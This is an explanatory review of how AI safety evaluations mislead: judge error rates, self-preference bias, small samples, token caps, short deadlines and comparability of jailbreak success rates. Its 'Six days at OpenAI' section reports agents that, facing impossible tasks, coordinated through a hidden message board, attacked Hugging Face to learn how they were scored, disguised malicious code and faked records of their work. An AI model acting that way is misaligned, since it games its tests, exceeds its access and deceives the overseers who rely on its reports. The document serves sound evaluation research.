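The HarmBench classifier does far better in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026), which compared it with three language-model judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, and was right on 90% of the responses. The language models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall was only 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. These figures imply that people found about 45% of the responses harmful, while the classifier would have labelled 53% harmful and the language models 36%, 8% and 3%.

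The low recall is weak evidence about the best current judges, because Gao used small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and a short, untuned prompt. The classifier also had an advantage, because the 596 responses come from the set its developers had used to validate it.

Changing only the style of a response can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, up from 12% for the originals. Two other judges, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, also missed more, by 20 and 10 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but raised more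 false alarms. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges.

A style shift like this can happen without intent to deceive. Gao found that someone trying to fool a judge can often succeed, and so did Eiras and colleagues.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested the same classifier on 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave under the GCG attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of these as successful attacks. The classifier missed 21 of them and raised only six false alarms. Putting the error rates from these studies into the formula shows what the classifier would report in each setting if the true rate were 10%:

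| Outputs with human labels | Recall | False positive rate | Reported rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gao: 596 validation responses | 97% | 16% | 24% |
| Eiras and colleagues: 100 responses, original style | 88% | 22% | 29% |
| Eiras and colleagues: the same responses as stories | 64% | 14% | 19% |
| Wan and colleagues: 1,040 responses to GCG | 56% | 0.6% | 6% |

The samples are small and the labellers used different standards, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it shows why an evaluator can't rely on the accuracy reported in the paper that introduced a judge. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the outputs being judged and on what the labellers count as harm, so a new attack or model can change both rates.

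### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference between judges comes from different ideas of harm. Of the 76 papers they reviewed on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They ran eight judges from these papers on the same outputs. Based on human labels, the attack success rates were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

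All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans labeled as successful attacks. The attack success rate therefore depended mostly on outputs that are hard to judge. This makes the near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* more worrying than the example with 9,000 easy refusals suggests.

Two of the judges gave opposite results for which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, a gap that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 3's rate was lower largely because the classifier missed fake news and fake reviews that the model had written. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. It flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, 32 of which were refusals, mostly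 of requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

Here too, a judge can make many mistakes and still produce a total close to the human one. Across both models, OpenAI's tool gave a figure of 5.6%, which is closer to the human figure of 4.6% than Llama Guard 3's 6.3%. But OpenAI's tool made 80 mistakes, compared with 23 for Llama Guard 3.

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success, not from mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Whether the story counts as a success depends on whether the evaluator is measuring compliance with the request or the potential for harm. The evaluator also chooses the scoring cutoff, which can change the reported rate. For one judge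 that rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Large differences between attacks remain whichever judge is used. An attack that disables a model's refusal mechanism scored far higher than GCG with every judge, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

Commercial and open-source scanners automate this whole process for people checking their own systems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular scanner whose built-in judges mostly match keywords and patterns. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same outputs. Grok and the built-in judges disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

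Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way depending on the judge. They calculated this possible range from how often Grok disagreed with another language model, GPT-5.2, rather than observing a change of that size. If two judges disagree on 33 of 100 outputs, their success rates can be up to 33 points apart, but they will be almost equal if each judge counts about half of the disputed outputs as successes.

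More accurate judging was cheap in this case. Grok matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 89% of the time, compared with 72% for the built-in judges, and using it for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. GPT-5.2 is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with a human labeller on 93% of 200 outputs, but the 17-point gain is probably too large to be an artefact of its errors.

### Judges from the model's own provider

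Developers often grade a model with another model from the same company, or with the model itself. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the physician Koyar Afrasyab tested how this affects a safety ranking. He took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply acknowledged the missing information or asked for it, and a confident answer counted as over-commitment. Four models from four companies replied, and the same four judged all the replies.

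When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it found over-commitment in 14% of its own replies, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three judges put its rate at 30%, which moved it to third place, behind Grok 4.3. The ranking from all four judges stayed the same when Afrasyab removed any one of them, and changed only when GPT-5.5 was the sole judge of its own replies.

GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models, so general leniency explains some of the gap. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimates that about 10 points remain. With 50 replies per model, the remaining gap is not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four companies, judges favoured their own provider's model ($p = 0.04$).

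Other studies mostly find the same bias, but its size varies widely. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 on a health benchmark. Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family on that benchmark, and the bias was smaller on criteria that are easy to verify. The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency towards a judge's own family across 7,489 decisions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such leniency when two models graded answers against a fixed rubric.

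A judge's general leniency is easy to mistake for favouritism. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models grade 3,000 messages from AI systems for psychological safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored messages from its own family almost a full point higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic did. But Gemini also scored the whole set about 0.7 points higher than they did, so a good part of the gap isn't favouritism. The other two judges were slightly harsher on their own families. (Keeman and Keeman release a competing judge of their own, which gives them an interest in finding fault with these.)

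An evaluator can avoid same-provider bias at almost no cost by choosing a judge from another company. Using several judges from different companies can be safer still if they make different mistakes.

### Shared errors

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, but the judges agree on every output, which evaluators may take as a sign of accuracy.

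The evidence suggests that judges share many of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two much cheaper classifiers on 5,003 grading decisions. These covered general grading and not only safety, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The language models also repeated 96% of the wrong verdicts in which one of the classifiers, Jev, was most confident. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about 50%.

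The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers and were often no more accurate. More expensive versions did not remove the shared errors. Using a more expensive judge, or more judges, can improve accuracy very little if they all misjudge the same outputs.

Safety judges show the same pattern. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several harmful behaviours but still contradicted the human labels. One judge was right on 59% of all outputs, but on only 30% of those that the other three all got wrong. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that seven Chinese-language safety judges differed in how they traded missed harms against false alarms, but all seven missed most of the unsafe responses when the harmful content was disguised in certain ways.

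Judges may also share a definition of "safe". Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges definitions of safety that differed from their built-in ones, and the judges rarely changed their verdicts. If a company's policy differs from the common view, every judge on a panel could ignore it. Shared false beliefs also cause judges to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, which inflates the scores of models weaker than itself.

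In the study by Keeman and Keeman, Gemini flagged failures in 9.7% of the messages that responded to a crisis, and Anthropic's Claude flagged 30.8%. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the effect of Gemini's leniency but doesn't remove it.

In the medical study, unanimous approval by the four judges was better evidence that a reply was acceptable than a split verdict, but clinicians still rejected some of the replies that all four approved. The judges unanimously approved 31 of the 50 replies that clinicians had also reviewed. The stricter of the two independent clinicians accepted 74% of those 31, and the more lenient one 84%. When the judges were not unanimous, the stricter clinician accepted a far smaller share. The clinicians themselves agreed on only 74% of the 50 replies, so no judge could have agreed with both on every reply.

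### Checklists and narrow criteria

Other studies report automated judges that agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web by planting one unreliable website among the search results and checking whether the agent's answer repeated the site's claims or followed its instructions. The judge, which had a checklist for each test case, agreed with two human labellers on 96% and 98% of 200 answers, and the labellers agreed with each other on 96%. When five different judges ruled on another 500 answers, each judge's rulings gave an attack success rate between 45.0% and 47.6%.

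The judge's task was easier here because the researchers had planted the harm and knew what it would look like. The judge only had to find specific claims in a text, not decide what counts as harmful. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, also gives its judge criteria written for each case. Two human labellers agreed with each other on 210 runs, and the judge matched them on 202 of those. Of the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared, the one closest to the human labels also used written criteria and gave a yes-or-no verdict.

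A judge's reliability also depends on the type of harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Keeman and Keeman found that their three judges mostly agreed on whether a conversation involved a crisis but hardly agreed on how empathetic a reply was. The high agreement figures are therefore believable for narrow questions, and the low ones for broad questions. Evaluators can often make a broad question narrower by writing better criteria, but some harms are hard to reduce to a checklist.

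A judge with a poor record can still do well on suitable outputs. Llama Guard 3 was one of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) it agreed with human labellers on 92 of 97 outputs (94.8%). All five errors were false alarms.

Many of these checks use small samples. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workspaces, reports 95% agreement for one judge on 40 cases and 100% for another on 20 cases, all labelled by one person. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 83% to 100%.

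High agreement is also weaker evidence that the reported figure is accurate when failures are rare. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.03, about as good as the judge for the search agents. If an agent fails 46% of the time, the reported rate is 46.2%, and the error hardly matters. If a safer agent fails 1% of the time, the reported rate is 3.9%, and three quarters of the counted failures are false positives.

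## What do small samples, short runs and short deadlines hide?

Even a perfect judge can assess only the outputs evaluators collect. To save time and money, evaluators often collect few outputs, stop agents before they finish, or end the whole evaluation within days.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. The measured failure rate is 0%, but a model that fails now and then could easily have got the same result. If it fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that the test leaves open is the one that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

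$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A two-sided 95% interval puts the limit a little higher, at about $3.7/n$.)

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
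| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Safety datasets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts. If a model answers each prompt once and gets a perfect score, its true failure rate could still be 3% with 100 prompts or 0.6% with 500.

A developer who wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and will often need more. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target, a test of 30,000 trials will have no failures only 22% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit on the rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

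The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests that matter. An evaluator can get 300 trials by sending 300 different requests once each or by sending three requests 100 times each. If every request has a 1% chance of success, both tests are equally likely to detect this. But if 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, a test with three requests will miss the problem 97% of the time, however often it repeats them. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should usually spend the money on new requests. Repeats are useful for measuring what happens when a user keeps asking.

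Even the limits in the table are probably optimistic. Beyer and colleagues note that the standard formulas leave out noise from random variation in a model's answers and from differences between the dataset's prompts and real ones. They also recalculated results from a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, who had large internal datasets. With only the public datasets, some of that paper's main findings would have been inconclusive.

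### Asking the same question many times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured what tests miss when they run each prompt only a few times. It adapts an engineering method in which testers expose electronics to heat, vibration or high voltage so that faults show up sooner. Language models are stressed instead with a higher sampling temperature and small changes to the prompt.

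Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 categories. One test imitated normal practice, with three answers to each prompt at a temperature of zero. The other collected more answers to each of the same prompts, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Some models with similar scores on the first test had substantially different failure rates on the second.

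A prompt that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time will produce three harmless answers in a row 73% of the time. An evaluator needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. At a temperature of zero, the three answers to each prompt are nearly identical, so the 270 answers contain little more information than 90 would. If all of them were harmless, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3.3%, compared with 1.1% for 270 independent answers.

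However, Broadwater's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the deeper test also used higher temperatures. Those alone could raise the failure rate, so only the deeper test's runs at temperature zero are directly comparable with the first test. Failures also include gibberish and answers that the judge couldn't classify, so a high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model often gives harmful answers. Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent but warns that they may not be. If they aren't, the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

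Researchers who study attacks usually set the temperature to zero. Repeating the test then doesn't help, because the model always chooses its most likely next word. Suppose the first word of an answer commits a model to refusing with probability 60% and to complying with probability 40%. At temperature zero, the model refuses every time and the evaluator reports a failure rate of 0%, but users with the normal settings would see it comply 40% of the time. Broadwater cites a 2025 study by Larsen in which models alternated between refusing and complying when the same harmful prompt was repeated with different random seeds and temperatures.

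Capability tests can also overstate how reliable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, the top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Chance alone would produce a gap of this size over a few tries. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries has an 86% chance of being right on all five. By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses a harmful request 97% of the time will comply at least once for about one in seven users who each ask five times.

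### Agents with a token budget

With agents, the length of each run matters as well as the number of runs. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an agent can use on a task. When the agent reaches the cap, the run ends and normally counts as a failure. According to a note from METR (2026), evaluations typically report a score at one fixed level of spending.

In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AISI tested frontier models on seven benchmarks, by The Decoder's count, in fields from cybersecurity and software engineering to mathematics and healthcare. It raised the token budget from low to high and recorded how performance changed, producing a curve for each model instead of a single score.

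| What AISI measured | Budgets compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million and 10 million tokens | up about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics and academic questions) | 1 million and 5 million | up about 22% |
| Time horizon on cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million and 50 million | about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Time horizon on cyber tasks, current frontier | 2.5 million and 50 million | about 2 hours to 14 hours |
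| HealthBench (healthcare) | usual budget and above | no further gain |

The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, about 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million. AISI's earlier study with the evaluator Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also concluded that cyber tests of recent models need large token budgets.

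An agent can use extra tokens to continue a single attempt, which lets it explore and correct its mistakes, or to make several separate attempts. Both help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The healthcare scores may have levelled off because an agent usually can't test whether its medical advice is right.

A token cap affects long tasks most. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found the smallest number of tokens any agent had needed to solve it. That number rose with the time a person would need. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. In one simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, every model with fewer than 30 million tokens failed. An evaluator with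 a lower cap would have recorded failures that were due more to the cap than to the models' abilities.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so a fixed cap hides more of their ability with each generation. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million. If the 4.7-month figure applied to the same models, their time horizons would double about every three months with the larger cap. A government that planned new safeguards around the 4.7-month figure could have much less time than it expected.

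The choice of budget cap can affect whether a model crosses a safety threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can carry out eight-hour cyber tasks. A current frontier model falls well short of that threshold with the smaller budget and far exceeds it with the larger one.

Not every test needs the largest possible budget. A score at 2.5 million tokens is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker with 2.5 million tokens could do, but it shouldn't be read as the limit of the model's ability, especially as token prices are falling. Gains from extra spending also don't continue forever. The METR note generally draws the curves for agents as flattening sooner than those for people, and its author thinks this is accurate for most tasks today. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single scores obscure trends in safety as well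 as capabilities, and proposes publishing performance at a range of budgets.

AISI measured what agents can do, but run length also affects how often they misbehave. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, it will break at least one in 18% of 40-hour runs. A finding that a model cheats in 4% of runs therefore means little unless the reader knows how long the runs were.

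### Tasks too long to measure well

Raising the token budget helps only if the test contains tasks hard enough to need it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's software tasks became too easy to give a precise estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

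The interval is so wide partly because METR had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the shorter ones. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed how long a person would need rather than timing one. More runs on the same tasks would narrow the interval only a little. To narrow it further, METR would have to create new long tasks, and timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week.

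*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who tests only short tasks and extrapolates could badly misjudge performance on long ones.

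By November 2026, METR had added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR also added more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

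Tasks that people must grade bring back the expense that automated grading had removed. A program can check whether code runs, but METR needed its own researchers to decide whether an evaluation designed by a model was worth having. Researchers will probably grade far fewer outputs than a program could, which makes the results less certain. If they had read only 10 designs and rejected them all, up to 26% of the model's designs could still be useful, at 95% confidence.

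Measuring the effect on people's work has also become harder. In a February progress report, METR (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. This complicates any study that measures productivity by how long each task takes.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program by using a particular flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them.

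In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from July 29 to July 31, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth, or about $67,000 a day. At that rate, a sixty-day investigation would use $4 million worth, excluding salaries.

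The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were 2 million tokens, one person would need about 100 hours to read a single transcript and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read all the transcripts in under seven minutes.

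The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the explanations given by the agents they were reading about. When one of the attackers wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

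GPT-5.6 Sol had another disadvantage as an analyst, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without the model.

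The second and third visits improved the results considerably. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board. Until then, they had also thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a joint project. It was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. If the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned, the investigators would not have corrected that mistake.

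A lack of time also affected some of the published figures. The report estimates that 7% of the transcripts contain fake records of what an agent did, based on an automated search that found 96 cases. The investigators know that the search missed others, so the real share is probably higher. To find out how far the main organiser's influence reached, they randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 (30%) had received assignments that could be traced back to the organiser. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%.

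Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI limited the period under review to June 26 to July 13. This excluded the earlier use of message boards during training, which went back to May, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

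Most of those gaps came from the agreed scope and limits on access, so a longer visit on the same terms wouldn't have filled them. More time would mainly have let the investigators read more transcripts themselves and check the analysis agents' work. OpenAI, which knew far more about its own systems, published its own account the same day. It ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and didn't check its claims.

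The incident also shows what short runs can miss. The first agents started on July 7, the main message board appeared late on July 8, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. If OpenAI had stopped every agent after two days, it would have seen plenty of cheating but not that attack. It would also have missed the attack if it had tested one agent at a time, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they had found.

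### Days before a release

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced preliminary findings after four days, is the shortest well-documented case of outside testing before a release. An executive order from June 2026 lets the US government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, under a voluntary framework. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the framework but had not disclosed its contents. Thirty days is enough for many automated tests and a week-long agent run, but not for a study like the one in which novices spent two months on biology tasks with a model's help.

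A short deadline often leads to a small sample. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full agent evaluation as five runs of each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. If every run uses its whole budget, the total is almost 27 billion tokens. At 40 million tokens a minute, the limit that OpenAI first gave the incident investigators, the evaluation would take at least 11 hours. At 1 million tokens a minute, it would take almost 19 days. A tester with that lower limit and only four days could run each task once with the full budget, or five times with about 10 million tokens per run. Running each task once makes the result much noisier, while the smaller budget misses anything the agents could do only with more than 10 million tokens.

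Deadlines also leave little time to find out whether a surprising score comes from the model or from a fault in the test. If the developer changes the model in the meantime, the tester has to repeat at least some of the work on the new version.

### Which way the figures move

Testing fewer requests can make most published failure rates too low, even though the errors cancel out on average. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, about nine in ten tests of 100 requests will find no failures, giving a published rate of 0%. Most of the others will find one failure, giving a rate of 1%, ten times the true rate.

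Other ways of using fewer samples do introduce a bias. Some tests count an attack as successful if any of several answers to a request is harmful, so making fewer attempts can only lower the attack success rate. This is one reason attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Switching off a model's randomness pushes the result for each request towards 0% or 100%. Since well-trained models refuse most harmful requests, this mostly hides failures.

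Short runs make models look less capable, and therefore usually safer, than they are. They also leave less time for misbehaviour. However, in the ExploitGym tests, impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. A very small budget can make an ordinary task impossible too, so agents that know their budget is running out might cheat more often, though none of these studies tested this.

Short deadlines also tend to make a model look safer, because problems that nobody had time to look for don't appear in the report. But they can make it look less safe when testers start with the most suspicious cases. The first 285 transcripts from OpenAI were such cases, so an estimate based on them of how many agents joined the attack would have been far too high. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of whom joined the attack, were also a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands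 of agents, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total.

A quick test is still useful for finding a problem, which takes far fewer trials than ruling one out. If a model fails 5% of the time, 59 independent trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and that failure is real however small the test was. SecureBio's preliminary findings, which showed that a model refused almost none of the dangerous requests, were useful for this reason.

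Quick tests can also be enough to compare models. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, distinguished one generation of models from the next. Beyer and colleagues recommend that new safety datasets include a small fixed subset for trying out ideas, while researchers keep using the full set for their main claims. They worry that people might come to accept results from the subset as sufficient. Another reason to run the full test on agents is that new models solve tasks that no earlier model could, and short runs predict poorly which ones.

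## What do these shortcuts do to published figures?

Readers mostly encounter these errors in papers about attacks, on public leaderboards and in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The figures there are usually used to compare one attack with another, or a model with a rival or an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), even "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Such a comparison can mislead even when both figures are accurate, because they may not measure the same thing.

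### When two attack success rates are comparable

Suppose an old jailbreak succeeds on 40% of harmful requests and a new one on 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these numbers to separate three claims. The first, that 65% is higher than 40%, only describes the results of two experiments. The second, that the new jailbreak would also do better on other requests, is an inference and needs a large enough sample. The third, that the new jailbreak is superior, is an evaluation and holds only if the two rates are a sensible basis for judging superiority.

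The paper treats each attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they mean, what the attacker can do, and how they combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying probabilities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

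The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an informative comparison. A mismatch is a problem when it favours the winner, because it could explain the win. If an attack with one attempt beats an attack with hundreds, the result still holds because the mismatch favoured the loser.

That happened in a study by Huang and colleagues. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string of characters. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG optimised its string for 500 steps and then got a single answer. With 392 answers, a request with only a 1% chance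 of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but this comparison can't show that. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether the settings themselves made the models more vulnerable. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. For example, if a higher temperature raises one request's chance of success from 0% to 2% and lowers another's from 60% to 58%, the average stays the same. But the first request's chance of at least one success in 49 tries rises from 0% to 63%, while the second's stays at practically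 100%.

### Fifty tries without a jailbreak

A jailbreak that relies on repeated tries should at least succeed more often than sending the unmodified request the same number of times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 tries per request, but their baseline gave each unmodified request only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a very high temperature of 2.0. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of these jailbreaks may do no better than repeating the unmodified request.

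The 83% probably overstates how many requests got a harmful answer, because the judge's false alarms build up over repeated tries. But the jailbreaks had about as many tries, so their figures have the same problem.

It is tempting to convert the 83% back into a chance per try. If every request had the same chance $p$ and the tries were independent, $p$ would be about 3.5%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{50} \approx 0.83.$$

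The conversion fails badly here. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 31% for this model with one try per request. If each request had a 31% chance on every try, then 50 tries would have succeeded on practically all of them. Requests differ in difficulty, and a mixture like this one fits both figures:

| Share of requests | Chance per try | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries |
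|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 58% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 17% | 0% | 0% |
| **All requests** | **31%** | **83%** |

The mixture is invented, and the 31% came from a different judge and probably from different settings. Repetition helps only with the middle group, because the first already succeeds on one try and the last never succeeds. Without knowing the mixture, a reader who sees 83% success within 50 tries can conclude only that the average chance per try is between 3.5%, if all requests are equally hard, and 83%, if each request either always works or never does. The formula gives the lowest possible figure when used to estimate one try from many, and the highest when used to estimate many tries from one.

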